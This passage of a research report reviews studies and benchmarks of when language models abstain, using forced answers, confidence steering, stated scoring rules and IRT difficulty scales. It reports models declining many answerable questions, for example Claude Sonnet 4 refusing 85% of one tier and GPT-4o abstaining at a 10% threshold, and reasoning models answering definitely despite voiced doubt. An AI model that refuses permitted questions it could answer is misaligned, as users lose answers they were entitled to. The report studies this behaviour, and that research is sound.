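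The prompt that forces an answer may also change the answer. Moon asked open models every question with an instruction never to abstain, then checked which of their abstentions had withheld a right answer. The models' own abstentions withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 than the same number of abstentions chosen by asking each model whether its answer was correct. But the results of such comparisons depended on how answers that differed between prompts were treated, and some also depended on the grader.

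Pan and colleagues found that whether a model answered correctly was the same across their prompts more than 90% of the time. But a model that is right 5% of the time would reach 90% agreement even if its right answers under the two prompts were unrelated. They also count a second refusal as a wrong answer, which makes the original abstention look justified without testing it.

A difficulty scale could reduce the noise by pooling similar items. Suppose other items suggest that a model has a 26% chance on a declined question, and that this estimate should count as much as two forced answers. One right answer would raise it to (2 × 0.26 + 1) / 3 = 51%, and one wrong answer would lower it to 17%. The proper weight depends on the model. Model X in the earlier example has a 26% chance on every item, so a single forced answer should not change the estimate. Model Y always gives the same answer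 to the same question, so a single forced answer should replace the estimate entirely. Repeating a sample of the declined questions would show whether a real model is more like X or Y. The same sample could also correct the starting estimate, which is usually too high for questions that a model chose to decline.

The scale could also help show whether a model recognises gaps of its own or only questions that are hard for everyone, since declining the hard questions is enough to get a good J. Suppose the fitted curves predict 60 right answers on the 200 declined questions in the table and 470 on the other 800. Those predictions imply a J of 0.18, compared with the 0.22 observed. Recognising hard questions would then account for 0.18 of the model's J, and recognising its own gaps for only the remaining 0.04.

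Checking each model's accuracy on forced answers against the accuracy the curves predict would make it fairer to compare models that declined different questions. Two models might each get 25% of their forced answers right, but the curves might predict 25% for the first and 50% for the second. The first declined questions that any model of its ability would tend to miss, while the second declined questions that were unusually hard for it. But if the fit used a single ability for all subjects, a model that is weak in music could get the same credit as the second by declining every music question. If the fit included a separate music ability, the model would get credit only for how well it chose among the music questions.

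## Experiments on what makes a model abstain

Comparing abstentions with fitted curves can show whether a model declined the questions it was likely to get wrong, but not why it declined them. The model may have been unsure of its answer, or declined only because the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. Three studies separate these causes by changing the prompt, the options or the model's internal state. None tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their effect sizes may be out of date.

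### Confidence against difficulty

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to four models. In the first phase, the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its choice, and used another 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match success rates. The models couldn't abstain yet, so the option to do so can't have influenced this measure of confidence.

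The second phase added a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Kumaran and colleagues used a regression to predict its abstentions from its confidence in the first phase, the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's meaning. Measured in standard deviations, the effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor. Alone, confidence gave a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit, where 0 means no better than a constant) of 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty alone. Difficulty added little once confidence was in the regression (p = 0.053).

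A pseudo-R² of 0.106 is still low. Confidence was the best predictor tested, but GPT-4o often abstained when confident and answered when unsure.

GPT-4o also chose its abstentions poorly. It got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. If its preferred options had stayed the same in the second phase, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, and its abstentions would have withheld 53% of its right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, a J of only 0.10. This estimate is rough because its preferred option changed on 18% of the questions. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, GPT-4o would have done better to answer all the questions it declined.

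The prompt may partly explain this. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had a right answer. Choosing the fifth option could therefore be a wrong answer ("none of these is right") rather than an abstention.

### What the difficulty score measured

Kumaran and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 runs with the options shuffled, not by an IRT estimate. This success rate directly estimates GPT-4o's chance of being right, yet it barely predicted when GPT-4o abstained, so even an accurate P would probably predict abstentions poorly.

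P is still a reasonable standard for judging them. A judge is meant to assess whether the model would have been right, so it should detect a model that abstains with little regard to this. The regression also understates the role of difficulty if hard questions lower a model's confidence and low confidence then leads it to abstain, because holding confidence fixed removes that indirect effect. A score from 20 runs is also noisy, with a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, and this noise makes the score's effect look weaker than it is.

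The results for the other three models are closer to a test of IRT difficulty, because the study reused GPT-4o's score for them. The fitted coefficients imply the following abstention rates when difficulty is the only predictor:

| Model | Abstained overall | If GPT-4o was never right | If GPT-4o was always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 44% | 19% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 56% | 37% |
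| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 90% | 76% |

The models abstained more on questions that were hard for another model, but the relationship was weak. Qwen declined over a third of the questions that GPT-4o always got right. After controlling for confidence, difficulty still affected abstention for Gemma but had no clear effect for Qwen or DeepSeek.

One model's success rate is a poor substitute for a difficulty estimated from many models' results. GPT-4o's scores correlated at only 0.44 with Gemma's success rates over 20 runs. A pooled estimate would measure shared difficulty better and might predict abstention better, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

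### Changing the model's confidence and its threshold

A regression can't prove that low confidence causes abstention, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity directly. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and computed the average difference in its internal activity between the two groups. They then added or subtracted this difference while giving Gemma 500 other questions. Gemma's abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.

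This is strong evidence that they found something inside Gemma that controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. They sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference they added partly represents a leaning towards abstention. They also report that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so a change in how often it abstains is almost by definition a shift of this kind.

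The intervention made Gemma decline many more questions without making it much better at picking which ones to decline. At the lowest confidence setting, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the highest, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. The questions it answered only at the highest setting must therefore have had a success rate of about 51%, not much lower than the 59% on those it answered even at the lowest.

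In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they were too cautious. A model with 80% confidence should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80%. The fitted switching points were 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%, although blind guessing among four options would be correct 25% of the time.

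The prompt's wording also mattered. The prompt written for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

The models also abstain partly because of a self-assessment that has little to do with being right. When asked separately to rate their confidence in their first-phase answers, they did little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.60. The rescaled probabilities scored between 0.63 and 0.75. Yet the ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities and for difficulty.

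### Adding an "Unknown" option

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling and colleagues gave three small commercial models two sets of true-or-false logic puzzles and four sets of four-option exam questions. They then added an "Unknown" option, which the models chose for 34.5% of the puzzles but for no more than 7.4% of the questions in any exam set. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on the puzzles and 1.2 on the exams.

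When the researchers removed the option to decline and asked the declined puzzles again, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. After correcting for guessing, this means the models knew the answers to about 32% of these puzzles.

This share varied widely. GPT-5.4 nano abstained on 69% of the formal deduction puzzles, the highest rate in the study. When forced to answer the puzzles it had declined, it got only 52.5% right, which is hardly better than guessing, so it had little knowledge to withhold. That makes this one of the weakest cases against genuine uncertainty, although Ling and colleagues call it the clearest because the model declined more puzzles than it had previously got right.

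The extra option triggered the abstentions, but the models tended to use it on puzzles they were more likely to get wrong. Without it, they got 79% of all the puzzles right, but only 66% of those they declined when they had it. If the 66% holds for every abstention, the models withheld about 29% of their right answers and 57% of their wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.28.

Neither the meaning nor the position of the "Unknown" option seemed to matter much. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and some models' outputs described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Moving the option to another position changed the rate by at most 4.1 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining.

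Logical errors would explain the abstentions on the logic puzzles at least as well. Both sets come from datasets in which "Unknown" is the correct answer when the premises don't settle whether the conclusion is true. A model that chooses it may have tried to solve the puzzle and wrongly concluded that it has no solution. When the models were asked why they had abstained, their explanations cited the puzzle rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. Ling and colleagues take this as a failure of self-knowledge, but we would expect the same explanations from a model that had made a logical error. On puzzles whose correct answer was "Unknown", the models chose it 85% of the time.

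The gap between the formats is similarly hard to interpret, because the puzzles and the exams also differ in subject. Relabelling the true-or-false options as A, B and C made little difference, so the labels are not the cause. The closest match is LogiQA, a set of four-option reasoning questions, where the models abstained on 3.6% to 7.4%. That suggests that format matters, though a cleaner test would put the same questions in both formats.

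Difficulty only partly explained abstention. The rank correlation between abstention and the number of steps in a puzzle's proof was 0.32, and abstention could exceed 20% even on puzzles with one to three steps. This is a limited test of a difficulty scale because the number of steps is a rough measure of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps can be almost unrelated to the difficulty estimated from models' answers.

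### Stating the scoring rule

Moon studied short factual questions, for which "I abstain" is never a correct answer. The study tested 12 open checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from different stages of training of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, in which an abstention earns t points. On half of the 1,000 questions, Moon also tested the effect of one extra line instructing the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

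At t = 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The checkpoints abstained slightly less when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 without it, even though the stricter rule should make any model more cautious.

Because the questions were the same each time, these results show how far a boundary based on abstentions can move. Researchers can find such a boundary by fitting a curve to whether models respond instead of whether they are right, as *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) does for refusals to answer ideological questions. For a question with the average rates above, the chance of getting an answer falls from 80% to 9%. That is a shift of 3.7 units on a Rasch scale, although the models' knowledge has not changed.

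Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, unless the new threshold changes its confidence in its answer. The checkpoints were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and the worst one on 40%, when tested across five thresholds without the extra line. At t = 0.75, where a wrong answer effectively loses 3 points, every checkpoint did worse than it would have by always abstaining, losing between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as t rose, but also scored below constant abstention at 0.75 and 0.9.

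The checkpoints struggled to judge their own answers, and they also struggled to use a probability they were given. Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

#### Applying the threshold from outside

Moon then replaced the model's own decision to abstain with an external threshold. Each checkpoint had to answer every question and judge, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the probability the checkpoint gave to "true" into a chance of being right, and kept the answer only if this chance exceeded t. The table compares this threshold with the models' own decisions under the extra line. Points are per question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for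 an abstention.

| t | Answered: own / external | Right when answered: own / external | Points: own / external |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | 0.05 / 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.05 / 0.01 |

The external threshold was clearly better at t = 0.5, mainly because it led to many more answers. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, the external threshold was not clearly better at selecting which questions to answer. At t = 0.75, the difference in points was too small to be sure of. Perfect selection would have earned about 0.47 points at every threshold, so both methods missed most of the possible gain.

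This advantage depended on having known answers to similar questions. When Moon set the conversion using TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the external threshold accepted too many answers at t = 0.75 and lost about 0.26 points per question. An IRT judge also applies a threshold from outside, and would make the same kind of error if it used an ability estimated on familiar trivia to judge abstentions on obscure facts.

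Another of Moon's experiments comes closest to comparing abstention with a difficulty scale. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its converted chance of being right exceeded the threshold. The trained model didn't choose questions detectably better than a simple policy that ranked them by how often other models got them right. Moon concludes that the model had learned which questions are generally hard rather than which facts it didn't know. Training it on another model's record worked about as well as training it on its own record. Qwen2.5 7B learned better from its own record, so some models may learn more than general difficulty.

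Even after training, how often the model abstained depended on the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions that the trained OLMo model answered at t = 0.75 from 1% to over 90%.

### A right result and a good reason

An abstention can have the right result without a good reason, and vice versa. The result is right if the model's answer would have been wrong, and the reason is good if the model abstained because its estimated chance of being right was below the threshold.

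Under Moon's extra line, the final version of OLMo 3 declined about 97% of the questions at every threshold. When forced to answer the questions it had declined at t = 0.5, it got only 32% right. About two thirds of those abstentions therefore avoided a wrong answer, even though the model was declining nearly everything. Conversely, a model that correctly estimates an 80% chance of being right should abstain when a wrong answer loses 9 points, because the threshold is then 0.9. It will still give up a right answer four times out of five.

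IRT can be used to assess the expected result by comparing P with t. In the second case, if the curve is accurate, abstaining would therefore be justified even if a forced answer turned out to be right.

The curve can't show why a model abstained, because P depends only on the question's parameters and the model's ability. If Gemma declines a question, the abstention is classified the same way whether Gemma was unsure of the answer or Kumaran and colleagues had artificially lowered its confidence. An abstention can also be classified as a mistake even when the model correctly recognised that it had never learned that particular fact.

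Patterns over many questions give only indirect evidence of why a model abstains. A low average P on the declined questions would show that the model tends to decline hard ones, but it might do so because it is unsure of its answers or because it has learned to avoid unfamiliar names. The Refusal Index has the same limit, since it measures how abstentions correlate with errors. To test why the model abstains, researchers have to vary the stated threshold, which should change its decisions, and irrelevant wording, which should not.

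## Benchmarks that fix the boundary in advance

Fitted curves and forced answers both locate a model's knowledge boundary from its own results. Some benchmark designers instead decide beforehand which questions a model should decline. They separate questions that have an answer from questions that have none, so their boundary is the same for every model. For a question that has an answer the model doesn't know, this gives a different verdict on abstaining:

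| Question | Verdict from a label set in advance | Verdict from the model's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Has an answer, and the model knows it | Mistake | Mistake |
| Has an answer, but the model doesn't know it | Mistake | Sensible |
| Has no answer | Sensible | Sensible |

### Invented unknowns

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, divided 1,200 questions into four zones. The 960 questions in zones A to C come from public datasets, and the model should answer them. Zone A has better-known facts and Zone B lesser-known ones. Zone C has altered versions of public questions, for instance with a tempting wrong answer mentioned first. The 240 questions in Zone D have no answer key, and the model should say that it doesn't know. Meng and colleagues made them in three ways:

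- 96 ask about invented things, such as who created a mural for the civic hall of Alderport.
- 84 combine plausible elements into a link that no source supports, such as who won a certain medal for a certain radio series.
- 60 leave out something essential, such as which of two identical folders somebody moved.

They tested nine open models with 0.25 to 24 billion parameters on 1,080 of the questions. Their reliability score is the share of questions on which the model did what the label required. These are five of the results:

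| Model | Reliability | Right in A–C | Abstained in A–C | Abstained in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 57% | 48% | 6% | 92% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 54% | 44% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 34% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 28% | 33% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 41% | 0.1% | 11% |

Qwen3 8B declined every unknown question, but it also declined 312 of the 867 that had an answer. Meng and colleagues call those 312 abstentions unnecessary, which is too harsh because the model was right on only 54% of the answerable questions it attempted. Even on the generous assumption that it would have been as accurate on the questions it declined, about 145 of the 312 abstentions avoided a wrong answer. Forcing the model to answer would show the true number, but the study collected forced answers only from three other models.

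High abstention rates in Zone D also need caution. Meng and colleagues warn that they don't prove self-knowledge, because a model may be reacting to the way the questions were written. They trained a simple classifier on 120 questions, using only short strings of letters, single words and word pairs, and it separated Zone D from the rest of the test questions with an AUC of 0.98. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" pointed to Zone D. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples that the models weren't given, so its success doesn't show that the models used the same cues. Abstention also depended on the prompt. A more compact one raised Llama's rate in Zone D from 11% to 73%, while its share of right answers in the other zones fell only from 41% to 37%.

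The zones also don't rank questions by difficulty. Mistral did better in Zone C than in Zone B (47% against 29%), while Qwen3 8B did worse (18% against 31%), perhaps partly because its abstentions count as wrong. An IRT fit could estimate the difficulty of each answerable question, but with nine models the standard error would be at least 0.67.

### Missing information and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers more reasons for declining to answer. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions in total, some answerable and some not. A question counts as unanswerable if nobody knows the answer, the answer has changed since the model was trained, the question rests on a false premise or is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's meaning is unclear. One question gives a dog's medicine dose per kilogram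 and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight.

Few of these are gaps in what a model knows, since no amount of learning would reveal that dog's weight. Outdated facts are the exception. A newer model may know the current answer, so the label has to change with the model. AbstentionBench also counts pointing out a false premise as abstaining, but in this report's terms, a model that corrects the question about Neil Armstrong and Mars has answered it.

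Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that size made almost no difference to abstention among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. They also compared two models trained for reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

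Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general claim, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. But a later study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All the reasoning models were worse at abstaining when they should than at answering when they should, and this gap was larger than in the ordinary versions, though some of the difference could come from reasoning models being better at answering. When information was missing, the models needed no more than about a quarter of their reasoning to detect it, but they continued reasoning.

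The problem seems to depend on what training rewards. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded four small models for stopping once they had worked out whether anything was missing, which improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened reasoning by 44%. Evidence on larger recent models is thin. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, found that three of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never abstained under standard prompts. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of AbstentionBench on the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether reasoning training still causes this problem in them.

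A model trained to recognise its own limits can also look worse on such a benchmark. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an amount in between for "I don't know". On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined at least 73% of the time, mostly on problems it would otherwise have got wrong. But every AIME problem has an answer, so a benchmark with labels set in advance would count all these abstentions as mistakes. Arora and colleagues point out that AbstentionBench has no category for problems that are answerable but beyond the model.

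A fitted scale could supply that category, but one can't be fitted from the public data. The response table in Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* has 31 summary scores for 23 models but no results for individual questions.

### Obscurity as a difficulty scale

Another kind of benchmark contains only answerable questions and sorts them by how obscure the facts are. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the last includes one about which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill. Li wrote the questions to estimate the size of closed models from how many facts they know. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP* provides a response matrix for 170 models, and Li's revised paper covers 201.

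Six "landmark" models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determined the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and to the seventh tier if none did. Li describes the share of right answers in a tier as

L / (1 + e^(−k(log N − m))),

where N is the model's number of parameters. This is the IRT curve with the logarithm of size in place of ability, m as the difficulty, k as the slope, L as the ceiling and no guessing floor. Difficulty on this scale has a meaning outside the pool of models, because it corresponds to a model size. Across 93 open models, size explained 91% of the variance in overall accuracy, and ten times as many parameters added about 16 percentage points.

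A ladder like this suits IRT better than a mixed benchmark does. All its questions test recall of facts that a model can't work out, so it's more plausible that a single ability explains the results than when some questions need reasoning and others need memory. The tiers also provide questions near every model's boundary. GPT-5.5 got 67% of the sixth tier right, so with slopes of 1, those 200 questions could provide up to 44 units of information about its ability. If it had got 99% of them right, they would provide at most 2.

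However, the selection makes knowledge look more orderly than it is. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one didn't. This low share suggests that very large models know most of what very small ones know, though the easiest and hardest facts pass the test almost automatically. But the dropped questions may include facts that particular models know for reasons unrelated to size, so a single ability will fit the remaining questions better than it would fit factual knowledge in general.

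Public measures such as citations are also an imperfect guide to obscurity. Among 345 questions about computer scientists, a researcher's citations and h-index (another measure of publication record) together explained only about 35% of the variance in how many models recognised the person. Many more models recognised researchers credited with a widely used tool than their citations would suggest. For places and institutions, English Wikipedia page views were a better guide, with a correlation of 0.77 on 78 questions. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and that correlation applies to them, page views would reduce the uncertainty about a new question's difficulty to 0.63, compared with 0.92 for the text-based predictions that Krsteski and Meyer tested. Even then, when the predicted difficulty equals the model's ability, the probability of a correct answer could be anywhere from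 22% to 78%.

Some facts about famous subjects are obscure. For the most prominent entities, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Difficulty therefore depends on the particular fact, and grading questions by how famous their subjects are would give many of them the wrong difficulty.

### Refusals counted as wrong

Li scores a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which is also how ordinary accuracy works. But the questions about researchers include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. A model that follows this instruction can score lower than one that guesses.

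Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. On the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Under a Rasch curve, the difference in total score would put Sonnet 4 at least 0.9 units lower in ability. On Li's line, it would make Sonnet 4 look about 22 times smaller. Li thinks most of the gap reflects a greater readiness to refuse, but without forced answers nobody can tell how much Sonnet 4 knew. A curve that matched its fifth-tier results would give it at most a 15% chance of answering a typical question there correctly, and at t = 0.5 nearly all its refusals would count as justified.

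Goodness of fit can't show which scoring rule is better. When Li deducted 2 points for each wrong answer, the estimated size of Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, while that of GPT-4.1 fell from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. But the share of variance explained by size hardly changed, rising from 91% to 92%.

Li also released the raw responses, which allow a better approach. When GPT-4.1 didn't answer correctly in the three hardest tiers, it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing at least 98% of the time. Models like this answer almost as if they were forced to, so researchers could estimate the questions' difficulties from them alone, then ask the cautious models again without the option to refuse. The Stanford matrix alone isn't enough for this, because it records only whether each answer was correct.

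### Questions with no answer

The seventh tier of Li's benchmark shows why a fitted scale can't identify unanswerable questions. A question is placed there if every landmark fails it, whatever the reason. Some of these questions ask about very obscure facts, but others were faulty, such as one asking when Putnam was founded without saying which Putnam. Benjamin and Lawrence, who checked the first version in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, most of them in the harder tiers. Li's later audit removed 89 questions. When Li corrected wrong answer keys in the seventh tier, those questions all moved down to the fifth.

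Without a prior, an IRT fit can't give a finite difficulty to a question that every model misses, just as it can't for the items in the toy table that every model solved. Suppose 170 models, all with an ability of 0, attempt an item with a slope of 1. The probability that they all fail is 32% if the item's difficulty is 5, 86% if it is 7 and 99% if it is 10, and it keeps rising as the difficulty increases. With a normal prior on difficulty with a mean of 0, the most probable difficulty is 3.8 if the prior's standard deviation is 1 and 4.9 if it is 2.

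This may not matter for the models in the pool, since their predicted chance of success will be low and abstaining will look sensible. It matters for a much stronger model. At a difficulty of 3.8, a model with an ability of 5 would have a predicted 77% chance of success, even though the true chance is zero at any ability if the question has no answer. At t = 0.5, the judge would then count the model's abstention as a mistake.

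The four-parameter curve represents such a question as a flat line at zero when both the guessing floor and the ceiling are set to zero. But for models with abilities up to 2, a curve with a difficulty of 10 gives at most a 0.04% chance of a right answer, so no realistic response matrix could distinguish it from the flat line. A verified right answer from a stronger model would rule out the flat line, while more failures would fit both curves. In Li's seventh tier, the strongest models now get between 22% and 28% of questions right, though some of that is luck.

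Know2Guess marks abstentions on unanswerable questions (Zone D) as right, which avoids a column of zeros but changes what the column measures. A program that always replied "I don't know" would get every Zone D question right, and a fit to those questions alone would give it the highest ability. Accuracy on answerable questions and abstention in Zone D correlated at about 0.5 across the nine models, which is too weak a result from so few models to justify putting both on one scale. A separate scale could measure how well models recognise unanswerable questions if it also penalised them for declining answerable ones, but it would not show where their factual knowledge ends.

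IRT can estimate where a model's knowledge ends among questions that have answers, but someone has to establish by other means that an answer exists. For Zone D, Meng and colleagues used several reviewers and searched public sources for each question, though they accepted that no search can prove that a question has no answer.

AbstentionBench allows a more direct check in three of its mathematics and science datasets, which pair an answerable question with a copy that lacks the necessary context. A curve fitted to the complete versions would estimate the model's chance of solving each problem. If that chance is 90% and the model declines the incomplete copy, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. If it is only 10%, declining is still correct, but the model may have found the problem too hard without noticing that anything was missing.
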